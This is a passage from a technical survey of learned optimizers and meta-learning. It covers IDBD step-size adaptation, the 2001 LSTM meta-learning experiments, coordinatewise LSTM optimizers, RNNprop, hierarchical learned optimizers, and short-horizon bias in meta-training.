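The derivation starts from the loss ½δ². Gradient descent moves bᵢ against the slope of this loss, and since δ = y* − y, that means adding κδ · ∂y/∂bᵢ, where κ is a meta-step size picked by the user. The step size affects the output only through the weights. Sutton made the approximation that bᵢ affects only its own weight, which gives ∂y/∂bᵢ = xᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ stands for ∂wᵢ/∂bᵢ. The update is then

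bᵢ ← bᵢ + κδxᵢhᵢ

The quantity hᵢ measures how much larger the weight would now be if its log step size had been slightly larger all along. Differentiating the weight update gives a way to keep it current. The old weight contributes hᵢ. The step size contributes ηᵢδxᵢ, because the derivative of exp(bᵢ) is exp(bᵢ). The error contributes −ηᵢxᵢ²hᵢ, because a larger weight raises the output and so lowers δ. Together these give

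hᵢ ← hᵢ(1 − ηᵢxᵢ²) + ηᵢδxᵢ

with the bracket set to zero if it would be negative. So hᵢ is a fading memory of the weight's recent updates. If the latest update points the same way as the recent ones, the product δxᵢhᵢ is positive and the step size grows. If the updates keep reversing, the weight is overshooting and the step size shrinks.

For example, suppose one weight starts at 0, with x = 1, y* = 1, η = 0.1 and κ = 0.1. The first step moves w and h to 0.1 but leaves η unchanged, because h was still 0. On the second step, the error is 0.9, so b rises by 0.009 and η becomes 0.1009. On the third step, η rises to 0.1024 if the target stays at 1, or falls to 0.0988 if the target jumps to −1.

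IDBD stores a weight, a log step size and a trace for each connection, the same amount of memory as Adam. The trace carries the derivative forward through all the previous steps, so learning and meta-learning take place in a single run, without a separate outer loop.

Sutton tested IDBD on a problem with 20 random inputs. The correct weights for 15 of them were always zero. The other five were +1 or −1, and after every 20 examples one of the five changed sign. The best step sizes are near zero for the 15 irrelevant inputs, where any weight change is noise, and large for the other five. IDBD found the optimal step sizes and had a lower error than the delta rule with one step size for all weights.

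In *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, Degris, Javed, Sutton and colleagues (2024) ran this problem for 200,000 steps and included modern optimizers. IDBD did as well as plain gradient descent that had the irrelevant weights fixed at zero and used the best single step size for the other five. Adam and RMSProp (essentially Adam without momentum) did slightly worse than plain gradient descent with one step size for all the weights. Both divide each gradient by its typical size, but the typical sizes are all equal in this problem because the inputs have the same scale and share the same error, so neither optimizer can distinguish the weights that need to move from those that don't.

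In a version with two weights, the best step sizes were 0 and about 0.33. RMSProp moved both step sizes up or down together, and in two of three runs it ended further from the best pair than it had started. In another test, a single weight had to follow a drifting target through noise of variance 1. If the drift has standard deviation σ per step, the best step size is

(−σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²)) / 2

which is about 0.62 for σ = 1 and 0.91 for σ = 3. IDBD followed this value as σ changed. RMSProp went the wrong way, because faster drift causes larger errors and RMSProp responds to larger errors with smaller steps.

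All of these problems are linear, and Sutton's kind of method suits them. Adam's division is more useful in a deep network, where the layers' gradients differ in scale. IDBD also has a serious weakness, which is that the best κ depends heavily on the scale of the targets. When Degris and colleagues changed the size of the flipping weights from 0.1 to 10, the best κ moved by five orders of magnitude, while the best step size for plain gradient descent stayed the same. The update for bᵢ explains most of this shift, because δ and hᵢ both grow in proportion to the targets, so targets 100 times larger change bᵢ 10,000 times as fast. Having to search that widely for κ removes most of the benefit of not tuning η.

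Later researchers worked on these limits. Nicol Schraudolph extended the method to multilayer networks in 1999, and in 2012 Mahmood and colleagues, including Sutton, published Autostep, a version meant to need no tuning. Researchers still build on IDBD. *Learning to Forget* (2026), for example, combines it with weight decay for models that have to keep learning.

IDBD learns step sizes for the individual weights of one model, so they can't be reused on a different model. In *Meta-neural networks that learn by learning*, Naik and Mammone (1992) tried to transfer experience between problems by training a second network, the meta-neural network. It used information about the first network's training to set the step size and direction of its updates, based on strategies that had worked on earlier problems. They reported faster learning on several problems. Of the decade's methods, this one most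 resembles a modern learned optimizer because one trained network computes another's weight changes.

### The 2001 experiments

In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) returned to fixed-weight networks but no longer designed the learning algorithm by hand. They argued that any recurrent network is a learning machine, though a very inefficient one if its weights are random, and that ordinary gradient descent on those weights should make it learn better. They expected this to scale better than evolution, which can become impractical for large networks.

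The data had to differ from ordinary training data. A network that sees many examples of one function learns that function. To learn how to learn, it has to see many functions, each as a sequence of examples, and must get enough information to work out which function it is facing. Younger and colleagues provided this by adding the previous example's correct answer to the inputs. A sequence for XOR could begin like this:

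| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Previous target | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (from the previous function) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On step 1 the network has no information about the correct output. The answer for step 1 arrives on step 2 with new inputs, so the network has to store the old inputs to use it. By step 4 it has enough information to map the inputs 0 and 1 to 1. The outer loop used the current target only to calculate the error and adjust the weights. After meta-training the weights stayed fixed, and all further learning took place in the network's activations.

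They used three families of functions with two inputs. The Boolean family had all 16 functions of two binary inputs. The semi-linear family contained everything that a single neuron can compute with weights between −1 and 1:

y = ½[1 + tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃)]

The quadratic family was

y = ax₁² + bx₂² + cx₁x₂ + dx₁ + ex₂ + f

with all six coefficients between −1 and 1, and the outputs rescaled to lie between 0.2 and 0.8. For the Boolean family, one pass through the training data (an epoch) had 100 randomly chosen functions with 256 examples each, or 25,600 examples in total.

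Younger and colleagues tried several recurrent architectures, and only long short-term memory (LSTM) succeeded on all three function families. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) had designed LSTM to retain information over long sequences. The LSTM network for Boolean and semi-linear functions had six memory cells and six ordinary units. Quadratic functions needed 12 memory cells, six ordinary units, and a second hidden layer of 40 units.

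| Family | Examples per function | Meta-training epochs | Mean squared error on test data | Examples needed to learn a new function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 256 | 800 | 0.0058 | 10 |
| Semi-linear | 64 | 10,000 | 0.0008 | 10 |
| Semi-linear | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.0025 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 100 | 25,000 | 0.00068 | 35 |

(In their abstract, they give 30 examples for the quadratics instead of 35.)

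The Boolean learner was close to the theoretical limit. It takes an average of 8.3 random examples for all four input pairs to appear, and no learner can be sure of the function before then. The quadratic learner was further from its limit, because six well-chosen, noiseless examples determine the six coefficients exactly. Its typical final error was still small, about 4% of the output range.

The difference between the two semi-linear results is probably an effect of sequence length. The network trained on sequences of 64 examples learned a new function in 10 examples, while the one trained on sequences of 1,000 took 50. In a long sequence, the first few dozen examples contribute only a small part of the total error, so learning faster at the start does little to reduce the error that meta-training minimizes. This is an inference from two runs, which also differed in the number of epochs.

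Each network adapted its method to its family of functions. The Boolean learner used four memory cells as a binary code for the 16 functions, so it was identifying a function from a known list. All 16 had appeared in meta-training, so the Boolean test did not measure whether the network could learn an unfamiliar one. The semi-linear learner stored three continuous values, the same number as its family's parameters. The quadratic learner also used continuous values, and produced a signal roughly proportional to 1 divided by the step number. Younger and colleagues believed it used this signal to give early errors more influence. If so, gradient descent had produced a decaying step size, which is standard in hand-designed methods.

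### Why LSTM succeeded

Younger and colleagues credited two features of the LSTM memory cell, one of which is the loop that stores its value. The loop has a weight of exactly 1 and no squashing function, so a stored value stays the same until something changes it. With a loop weight of 0.9, less than 0.003% of a value would survive 100 steps. The fixed-weight synapse needs the same kind of loop. Younger and colleagues included LSTM in their tests because Yashwant Shitoot had pointed out in 1996 how similar it was to the earlier fixed-weight networks.

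The other feature is the input gate, which multiplies any signal entering the loop by a number between 0 and 1. The network can learn when to open the gate and, more importantly, when to keep it closed so that irrelevant signals don't overwrite what it has learned about the current function.

The constant loop also helps with meta-training. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber explained that in an ordinary recurrent network, error signals grow or shrink exponentially as they travel back through many steps. If they vanish, the outer loop cannot train the network to remember an example that would reduce an error 50 steps later. LSTM could learn connections between events more than 1,000 steps apart.

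Ordinary recurrent networks may also have failed for a more basic reason. *Are LSTMs Good Few-Shot Learners?* (2023) proves that a plain single-layer recurrent network followed by a linear layer cannot carry out a learning algorithm for classification, and gives an example of an LSTM with one added linear layer that can. Learning requires multiplying signals, such as an error by an input, and an LSTM's gates do this directly. However, the proof covers only the simplest recurrent networks, and deeper ones can approximate products.

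### The lull from 2001 to 2016

Andrychowicz and colleagues built on this work in 2016, when they gave an LSTM the gradients of another network and used it to update each of that network's weights. The 2001 learner received targets instead of gradients and had no second network to train. We can only infer why so little happened in the fifteen years between.

Size was probably the main obstacle. A fixed-weight learner has to store everything it learns in its signals. To learn 10,000 values, it needs at least 10,000 memory loops, and connecting them all to each other takes 100 million weights. Andrychowicz and colleagues rejected a fully connected recurrent optimizer for this reason. Kirsch and Schmidhuber, in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, argue that having so many weights per learned value also makes a learner less general, because a simple learning algorithm that works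 on many problems should have far fewer meta-parameters than learned values, and a recurrent network of the 2001 type has far more.

The cost of computing must have mattered too. Meta-training on 16 Boolean functions took about 20 million examples, and Schmidhuber estimates that computing in the mid-1990s cost 100,000 times as much as in 2026. Few people trained large networks in 2001, so a better optimizer would have had few users. Some related work continued in other fields. *Dynamical learning of dynamics* (2019) cites papers from 1996 to 2004 on fixed-weight and adaptive recurrent networks, including one on a single controller for several systems. In 2006, researchers applied Schraudolph's version of IDBD to tracking human motion.

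Meanwhile, hand-designed methods had begun to give every weight its own step size without meta-training. Rprop, which Martin Riedmiller and Heinrich Braun introduced in the early 1990s, uses only the sign of each gradient. It multiplies a weight's step size by 1.2 if the gradient has the same sign as on the previous step, and halves the step size if the sign has changed. Rprop follows the same reasoning as IDBD but adjusts step sizes with two constants instead of a derivative.

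Rprop works well when each gradient comes from the whole dataset, but poorly when each comes from a small random batch. Suppose a weight has a gradient of 1 on four batches and −4 on the fifth. The average is zero, so the weight should stay where it is. Starting with a step of size s, Rprop moves it by s, 1.2s, 1.44s and 1.73s in one direction, and then by only 0.86s back. RMSProp, from 2012, instead divides the gradient by a running average of its size. That average changes slowly, so the five steps almost cancel.

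Adam followed in 2014. A learned optimizer in 2016 therefore had to outperform a cheap method that often needed only its learning rate tuned.

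## 2016–2017: one recurrent network applied to every weight

In June 2016, two groups published learned optimizers that train neural networks from their gradients. Andrychowicz and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, meta-trained theirs by backpropagation, while Li and Malik used reinforcement learning in *Learning to Optimize*. Both optimizers beat hand-designed methods on problems similar to those they were meta-trained on. The following year, researchers mostly tried to make learned optimizers keep working on longer runs and different networks.

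### A copy of the same LSTM for every weight

The recurrent learners of 2001 kept everything they learned in their own signals, so they could only handle tiny problems. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the recurrent network a smaller job. Their LSTM updates a single weight, and a separate copy of it runs for every weight of the optimizee. At each step, ordinary backpropagation supplies the gradient gᵢ of weight i, and that weight's copy computes

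(Δθᵢ, new hᵢ) = m(gᵢ, hᵢ; φ)

Here Δθᵢ is the amount to add to the weight, and hᵢ is that copy's hidden state, its memory of earlier gradients. All copies share the meta-parameters φ.

The LSTM has two layers of 20 memory cells each. At every step, its forget gate multiplies the value stored in each cell by a number between 0 and 1. If that number stays at 0.9 and the gradients enter the cell unchanged, the cell computes u ← 0.9u + g, which is momentum. An LSTM can do more than momentum because its gate values can change with the gradients.

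An LSTM of this shape with two inputs has about 5,100 meta-parameters whether it trains a hundred weights or a million, because each weight uses a copy of the same LSTM. The order of the weights doesn't matter.

The hidden states grow with the size of the optimizee. Each of the 40 cells has a stored value and an output, so the optimizer keeps 80 numbers per weight, compared with Adam's two. For one network in the experiments, with 15,910 weights, that comes to about 1.3 million numbers.

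The copies also receive no information about the layer they are in or the gradients of other weights. Andrychowicz and colleagues sketched two ways to connect them. One averages the outputs of certain cells across all the weights, which lets the optimizer shrink every update when the gradients as a whole become too large. The other adds a shared memory that could let the optimizer imitate BFGS, a classical method that builds up an estimate of the curvature between pairs of weights. Their main experiments used the unconnected version.

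### Turning gradients into usable inputs

Gradients in different layers can differ in size by factors of thousands, and a neural network tends to ignore small variations in its inputs when other inputs are much larger. An LSTM that received 0.01 and 0.0001 directly would respond to both almost as if they were zero. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore replaced each gradient g with two numbers:

- (log|g| / p, sign of g) if |g| is at least e⁻ᵖ
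- (−1, eᵖg) if |g| is smaller

They set p to 10, which puts the boundary at about 0.000045. Some examples:

| Gradient | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −0.46 | 1 |
| −0.01 | −0.46 | −1 |
| 0.0001 | −0.92 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | −1 | 0.22 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 |

The logarithm turns a ratio between gradients into a difference that the LSTM can easily detect. Small gradients need a separate formula because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the gradient approaches zero. Multiplying all the gradients by a suitable constant also worked, but was a little less reliable.

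Adam's division removes the overall scale of the gradients, but this formula keeps it. If all the gradients become 100 times larger, the first input rises by 0.46, and the LSTM may produce a different update. Keeping the scale gives the LSTM more information, but also lets it depend on the gradient scale of the network it was meta-trained on.

### Meta-training in segments of 20 steps

The meta-loss was the unweighted sum of the optimizee's losses at every step of the run, so the outer loop could update φ before a run ended. In most of the experiments, a run lasted 100 steps and the outer loop updated φ after each 20-step segment. The optimizee's weights and the recurrent network's hidden states carried over from one segment to the next, but backpropagation stopped at the boundary. The meta-gradient therefore omitted the effect of updates in one segment on losses in later ones.

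Andrychowicz and colleagues also simplified the meta-gradient by treating the gradients that the LSTM receives as fixed numbers. This removed the second derivatives of the loss, which are needed to track how a change in φ affects the gradients on later steps.

The one-weight example from the first section shows how this can make the outer loop change η in the wrong direction. Take the loss ½x², start at x = 1, and run gradient descent for two steps with η = 1.5. The step size is too large, so x overshoots to −0.5 and then to 0.25. The exact derivative of the final loss with respect to η is 0.25, so the outer loop correctly reduces η. With the gradients treated as fixed, the derivative is −0.125, and the outer loop increases η. For the sum of both losses, the exact derivative is 0.75 and the simplified one is 0.375, so the outer loop still reduces η, only more slowly. Summing the losses corrects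 the direction here, but that isn't guaranteed in every case.

### From quadratic functions to styled images

The baselines were plain gradient descent, RMSProp, Adam, and Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights. Andrychowicz and colleagues tuned each method's learning rate separately for each problem and left the other settings at their defaults.

The simplest problems were random quadratic functions

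f(θ) = ‖Wθ − y‖²

with ten values in θ and random numbers in the 10×10 matrix W and the vector y. On new functions of the same kind, the LSTM reached much lower losses than any baseline within 100 steps.

They then meta-trained an LSTM to train a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network had one hidden layer of 20 sigmoid units. Only its initial weights and the random batches of 128 images changed from run to run, so meta-training used essentially one task. The LSTM beat the baselines by a wide margin over 100 steps and stayed ahead when the run continued to 200. These runs are short, since 100 batches cover about a fifth of MNIST's 60,000 training images.

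Without further meta-training, the same LSTM also beat the baselines on a network with 40 hidden units and on one with two hidden layers. It failed when Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the sigmoid units with ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The researchers attributed the failure to the different dynamics of training with ReLUs.

In the next experiment, the optimizee was a convolutional network with ReLUs, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. An optimizer meta-trained on this network trained it much faster than the baselines did. The failure on MNIST therefore came from meta-training on one type of unit and testing on another, not from ReLUs themselves. A single LSTM was not enough for the convolutional network, so Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained one for the convolutional layers and another for the fully connected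 layers. This shows that the ideal rule isn't the same for every weight. The learned optimizer did almost as well on categories of images not used in meta-training.

The last experiment was neural art, which combines the content of one image with the style of another. A fixed network measures how well an image matches both, and the optimizer changes the red, green and blue values of each pixel to improve the match. A 64×64 image has 12,288 of these values. Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained the LSTM on 1,800 content images with a single style. The LSTM beat the baselines on new images, and it still performed very well with a new style on 128×128 images, which have 49,152 values.

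This was the clearest demonstration that a coordinatewise rule can handle a larger problem than any it was meta-trained on. But a fourfold increase is modest, and the loss had the same form at both sizes. The optimizer failed the ReLU test, which kept the network the same size and changed only the shape of the loss.

### The optimizer as a policy

Li and Malik described an optimizer's update rule as a reinforcement learning policy, which maps states to actions. The state consists of the current weights and the recent gradients and losses, and the action is the next step to take. Each action is scored by the loss at the new weights. Training minimizes the sum of these losses over a run, which is the same objective that Andrychowicz and colleagues used, but it does not need to backpropagate through the run.

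Li and Malik's policy was a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. It received the last 25 gradients and 25 recent changes in the loss. They trained it by guided policy search, a method from robotics, which repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy on each training problem, 20 times for 40 steps.
2. Fit a simple linear model of how gradients and losses respond to steps in the neighbourhood of those runs.
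3. Use this model to calculate better runs that stay close to the current ones, because the model is only accurate nearby.
4. Train the policy by ordinary supervised learning to take the steps in the better runs.

For the first round, the target runs came from gradient descent with momentum, using the best settings for each problem. The policy therefore began by imitating a good hand-designed optimizer and then improved on it.

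The three test problems were very small. They were logistic regression (a single-layer classifier) with three inputs, a form of linear regression that limits the influence of outliers, and a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, which has 12 weights. On the network, the learned policy clearly beat gradient descent, momentum and two classical methods, conjugate gradient and L-BFGS. On linear regression, it trailed momentum for about 30 steps, then overtook it. On logistic regression, L-BFGS reached slightly better solutions, but it and conjugate gradient diverged or oscillated on 6% of the problems, which Li and Malik left out of the averages.

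The conference version of *Learning to Optimize* (Li and Malik, 2017) also plots runs on logistic regression problems with two weights, where the policy sometimes overshoots the minimum and then recovers without oscillating. The policy finished in five steps on all four problems shown, while L-BFGS took between 2 and 26.

A policy of this kind works for only one size of problem, since its inputs include a gradient for every weight. The computation required for guided policy search also grows with the cube of the number of values in the state. Li and Malik (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Neural Nets*, solved both problems by treating each weight matrix and each bias vector as a group, with one rule applied separately to each weight in the group. A two-layer network has four groups, however wide it is.

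They meta-trained on a single task, training an MNIST network with 48 inputs, 48 hidden units and about 2,800 weights, in runs of 400 steps. They then tested the optimizer on the Toronto Faces Dataset, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and it lowered the loss fastest on all three. It also performed best with batches of 10 images instead of 64, and on networks with about eight times as many weights, though there it oscillated at first. It still behaved reasonably when the runs continued to 800 steps.

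Li and Malik's comparison was a less demanding test of the learned optimizer than the one by Andrychowicz and colleagues. Li and Malik tuned all the hand-designed methods on the MNIST task and did not retune them for the new datasets. This is a fair test of which optimizer transfers best without adjustment, but practitioners do adjust Adam's learning rate for a new problem, and the experiment does not show whether the learned optimizer would still win after that adjustment.

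### The argument from compounding errors

Li writes on a research page that they used reinforcement learning "to avoid the problem of compounding errors". The term comes from imitation learning, where a system learns from recorded examples of good behaviour. According to *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026), small errors at single steps can move such a system away from the situations in its training data, with potentially catastrophic results.

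Suppose an optimizer network learns to copy the steps of good training runs. Its first step is slightly wrong, so it reaches weights slightly different from those in the recorded runs, and the gradients there are different too. It was not trained on these gradients, so its next step is worse, and the one after that is worse again. If the deviation grew by 10% at every step, it would be 45 times as large after 40 steps. Guided policy search counters this by discarding the old runs in each round and collecting new ones with the current network, so the network trains on the situations its own errors lead to.

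The argument is convincing against copying a fixed set of runs, but Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their LSTM on its own runs, with a meta-gradient that accounts for how an early step affects later losses, at least within a segment. The argument applies to their method to the extent that they simplified the meta-gradient. By treating the incoming gradients as fixed, they ignored how errors compound when a bad step changes the gradients after it. Stopping at 20 steps also hides any errors that take longer to build up.

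Li later took a stronger view. According to the abstract of Li's talk in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Meta-Learning* (2020), backpropagation, the most straightforward way to learn an optimizer, "does not work", and reinforcement learning is the solution.

Li and Malik had some evidence for this. They meta-trained the LSTM of Andrychowicz and colleagues on their own MNIST task, also with 400-step runs. With the original network size, it did well on CIFAR but could not reach the minimum on the faces. With larger networks, it slowly diverged on both the faces and CIFAR-10. However, Li and Malik's optimizer also received different inputs. These were relative changes in the loss and partly normalized gradients, which vary less from one problem to another, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of reinforcement learning.

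### Normalized inputs and random scaling

In *Learning Gradient Descent*, Lv, Jiang and Li (2017) kept backpropagation but changed the inputs and the training tasks. They reproduced the LSTM optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues and ran it for 10,000 steps on the network it was meta-trained on. It stopped making progress after about 400 steps, and the loss then rose dramatically.

They illustrate the likely cause with the loss λθ². If λ is always 1 in meta-training, the gradient is 2θ, so the best rule is to subtract half the gradient, which takes the weight to zero in one step. If λ is 10 in the test, the gradient is 20θ, and the same rule moves the weight from θ to −9θ. Each further step multiplies the error by nine. A rule can thus be perfect in meta-training and still diverge in the test because it is fitted to one step size.

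Their optimizer, RNNprop, has the same two-layer LSTM but receives two numbers based on Adam's running averages:

m̂ₜ / √v̂ₜ and gₜ / √v̂ₜ

Multiplying the loss by a constant does not change either of the LSTM's two inputs. An LSTM that only multiplied the first input by a constant would be Adam, and one that did the same with the second would be RMSProp, so the search starts close to good optimizers. A function limits each update the LSTM outputs to at most 0.1, which prevents the very large steps that can ruin a training run.

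Normalized inputs do not show how far each weight has to move. To train the optimizer to infer this, Lv and colleagues used random scaling in meta-training. They replaced the loss f(θ) with f(cθ), where c contains a different random number for each weight, and divided the initial weights by c. If a weight has c = 20, its gradient becomes 20 times larger and its distance from the solution becomes 20 times smaller. Normalization hides the change in the gradient, so the initial inputs stay the same, but the right step is only a twentieth as large. The optimizer can infer this only from later inputs, such as gradients that change sign because it has overshot. The random numbers ranged from about 0.05 to 20, so the right step sizes varied by a factor of 400 and the optimizer could not rely on memorizing one.

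They also added an easy problem to each task. They gave the optimizee 20 extra values xᵢ and added the average of (xᵢ − vᵢ)² to its loss, where the vᵢ are random targets. This function is convex, with a single minimum and no noise. Early in meta-training, an LSTM makes no steady progress on a neural network's loss, but it quickly learns to move these extra values toward their targets. Since all the copies share φ, what it learns there also applies to the network's weights.

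Lv and colleagues meta-trained both optimizers on the MNIST network with 20 sigmoid units and then changed its activation function. The table gives the losses after training, with a carefully chosen learning rate for Adam:

| Activation | LSTM of Andrychowicz and colleagues | RNNprop | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| tanh | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| ReLU | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
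| ELU | 13.51 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Guessing all ten digits with equal probability gives a loss of 2.3, so the ELU network trained with the older optimizer did far worse than uniform guessing. The older optimizer was still the best on the sigmoid network, its original task. RNNprop did somewhat worse on that task but was usable on all four.

RNNprop was meta-trained on runs of only 100 steps, but it roughly matched the hand-designed methods over 2,000 steps. Over 10,000 steps its loss kept falling, but more and more slowly, and the tuned methods overtook it. Adam did better only with a learning rate between 0.004 and 0.01, so RNNprop remained a reasonable choice for someone unwilling to tune the learning rate.

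RNNprop also outperformed Adam on networks with more hidden layers, until the networks became so deep that neither optimizer could reduce the loss in 100 steps. The best hand-designed method beat RNNprop on two of three convolutional networks. On a small LSTM trained to predict the next value of a noisy sine wave, RNNprop reached a loss of 0.55, close to the best hand-designed result of 0.54, while the older learned optimizer ended at 26.43.

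Lv and colleagues removed their changes one at a time and tested each version on the ReLU network. Random scaling made the most difference. The convex terms mattered less, and after 15,000 rounds of meta-training, RNNprop's loss was 0.27 with them and 0.32 without. These results also weaken the case for reinforcement learning, because better inputs and more varied tasks eliminated much of the failure that Li and Malik observed, even though backpropagation still stopped every 20 steps.

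### Separate networks for the weight, the layer and the whole model

RNNprop still gave each weight a large LSTM with no information about the others. Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, changed both of these things by arranging recurrent networks in three levels:

- A Parameter RNN, with only 10 hidden units, runs for every weight.
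- A Tensor RNN, with 20 hidden units, runs for every weight matrix and every bias vector.
- A single Global RNN, also with 20 hidden units, runs for the whole optimizee.

For the MNIST network with 20 hidden units, for example, the optimizer would use 15,910 Parameter RNNs, four Tensor RNNs and one Global RNN. All the Parameter RNNs share one set of meta-parameters, and all the Tensor RNNs share another, so the optimizer can still train a network of any size.

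At every step, the Parameter RNNs update their hidden states first. Each Tensor RNN then receives the average hidden state of the Parameter RNNs in its matrix or vector, and the Global RNN receives averages from the levels below it. The higher networks send information back down as a bias, a set of numbers added to the inputs of the lower networks on the next step. If the gradients throughout a layer suddenly become noisy, the average changes, and the Tensor RNN can make all of that layer's Parameter RNNs take smaller steps. A Parameter RNN can be small because the larger networks track anything that concerns the whole layer or model. These larger networks add little computation because there are so few of them. Removing the Global RNN made performance slightly worse even on simple problems.

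The inputs are normalized gradients, as in RNNprop, but averaged over several periods, each twice as long as the one before. Differences between the short and long averages indicate how quickly the gradient is changing and how noisy it is. The optimizer can also calculate the gradient at a point slightly away from the current weights, as Nesterov momentum does.

The output has two parts, a direction d and a log step length η. For a matrix with N weights, the update is

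Δθ = exp(η) · d / (‖d‖ / N)

Doubling every number in d doesn't change the update, so only η controls its size. The recurrent network outputs a change Δη, which the optimizer adds to a running average of past values of η. With Δη = 0.69, for example, the step becomes twice as long as that average would give. Wichrowska and colleagues started every meta-training run with a random step length between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² and did not give the network its value. As with random scaling, the optimizer had to determine from the gradients whether its steps were too long or too short.

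### Small synthetic tasks and a test on ImageNet

Wichrowska and colleagues used no neural networks in meta-training. Their tasks were small functions that each reproduced some difficulty of optimization:

- two-dimensional functions from the optimization literature, such as Rosenbrock's curved valley
- quadratic bowls and logistic regression, with batches of different sizes or added noise
- problems where progress is necessarily slow, including an oscillating valley with its minimum at infinity
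- modified versions of these problems, with most of the gradients set to zero, the weights rescaled, the loss raised to a power, or several problems joined together

Such tasks take little compute, and their variety keeps an optimizer from relying on the features of one loss. Chalmers found the same benefit from varied tasks in 1990.

The meta-loss was the average logarithm of the loss. Reducing a loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 hardly affects an ordinary average, but with logarithms it counts as much as reducing it from 1 to 0.01, so improvements late in a run still matter. Wichrowska and colleagues chose run lengths at random, and some runs were very long. The average works out to about 13,000 steps from the distributions they give, in segments of about 250. They also included the second derivatives that Andrychowicz and colleagues had dropped because of limitations in their software. Meta-training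 took at least 40 million updates, spread over 1,000 machines in parallel.

The resulting optimizer trained both a fully connected and a convolutional ReLU network on MNIST about as well as Adam and RMSProp. The LSTM of Andrychowicz and colleagues, meta-trained on a sigmoid network, failed on both. On four other new problems, the hierarchical optimizer matched hand-designed methods with tuned learning rates. It was much slower than Adam per step when batches were small, but the gap narrowed with larger batches, which lengthen the gradient calculation but not the optimizer's own computation.

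The hardest test was training two large image classifiers of the time, Inception V3 and ResNet V2, on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. No earlier learned optimizer had come close to this scale. For the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps, the learned optimizer kept up with hand-designed methods that used the best published settings for each network. It then stopped making progress and the loss went back up, settling at around 6.5 for Inception V3. If that figure is the ordinary classification loss, the optimizer had undone nearly everything the network had learned, since giving all 1,000 categories the same probability produces a loss of 6.9.

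Wichrowska and colleagues left this problem to future work, but their account of meta-training suggests a cause. The optimizer often solved the small tasks almost exactly early in the run, after which the meta-loss provided little useful information. Long runs therefore did little to train it for the slow, noisy progress that a large network makes after thousands of steps. For the Inception V3 test, they had already tried to correct this by adding random noise to the weights throughout meta-training, so that there was always something left to optimize, but the optimizer still stalled. Backpropagation through segments of a few hundred steps also favours updates that reduce the loss quickly, a bias that other researchers soon analysed.

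## 2017–2021: why long training runs broke meta-training

RNNprop and the hierarchical optimizer, both built in 2017 for longer runs, still fell behind hand-designed methods when a run went on long enough. Over the next four years, researchers found problems with both short and long unrolls. Short unrolls favor steps that lower the loss immediately, even if they leave the network badly trained later, while long unrolls can produce meta-gradients too large and erratic for the outer loop to use.

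### Greedy steps on a noisy quadratic

In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018), Wu, Ren and colleagues named the first problem short-horizon bias. They analysed it on quadratic losses where each batch of data randomly shifts the apparent minimum, and the effect appears even with only two weights.

Take the loss ½x² + ½ · 0.01y², which is steep in x and shallow in y. At the start x² = 1 and y² = 100, so each weight contributes 0.5 to a loss of 1. The random shift has variance 1 for x, and y has no noise. If X and Y are the expected values of x² and y², a gradient descent step of size η changes them as follows:

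X ← (1 − η)²X + η²
Y ← (1 − 0.01η)²Y

The term η² is the noise that the step adds to x. To minimize the loss one step ahead, set the derivative with respect to η to zero, which gives

η = (X + 0.0001Y) / (X + 1 + 0.000001Y)

The first greedy step size is 0.505, and the next two are 0.340 and 0.257. As x approaches its minimum, noise makes up more of its error, and the quickest way to lower the loss is to take smaller steps. After 100 steps η is only about 0.02. The table compares this schedule with two others:

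| Step sizes | Loss after 90 steps | Loss after 100 steps | Part due to x | Part due to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the next step | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 throughout | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 1 for 90 steps, then 1/2, 1/3, … 1/11 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The greedy schedule almost eliminates the error in x but hardly moves y. Progress on y depends on the sum of all the step sizes, which is about 5 for the greedy schedule and 50 for the constant one. But the greedy schedule is ahead for about the first 50 steps, so meta-training with a horizon of 20 steps would select it. The third schedule has the highest loss of the three after 90 steps but ends with by far the lowest. It keeps the steps large while y is still far from its optimum, then removes the noise in x within ten steps.

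Short-horizon bias occurs only when gradients are noisy and curvature is unequal across directions. Wu and colleagues proved that greedy step sizes are optimal for gradient descent if every direction has the same curvature and noise. Earlier work had shown that greedy choices of step size and momentum are optimal on a quadratic without noise. Neural networks usually have both noisy gradients and very unequal curvature.

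On a noisy quadratic with 1,000 weights, a schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 reduced it to 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best constant settings and 63.86 for the greedy schedule. As in the small example, the optimized schedule kept its learning rate high at first and began to lower it after 50 steps.

Wu and colleagues found the same bias on a real network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on MNIST. They tuned the initial learning rate and the speed of its decay for horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, training loss was more than 1,000 times as high with the schedule tuned for 100 steps as with the one tuned for 20,000. They gave the outer loop plenty of computation and exact derivatives, so the bias came from the meta-loss, and a better outer optimizer would only have found the greedy schedule more reliably.

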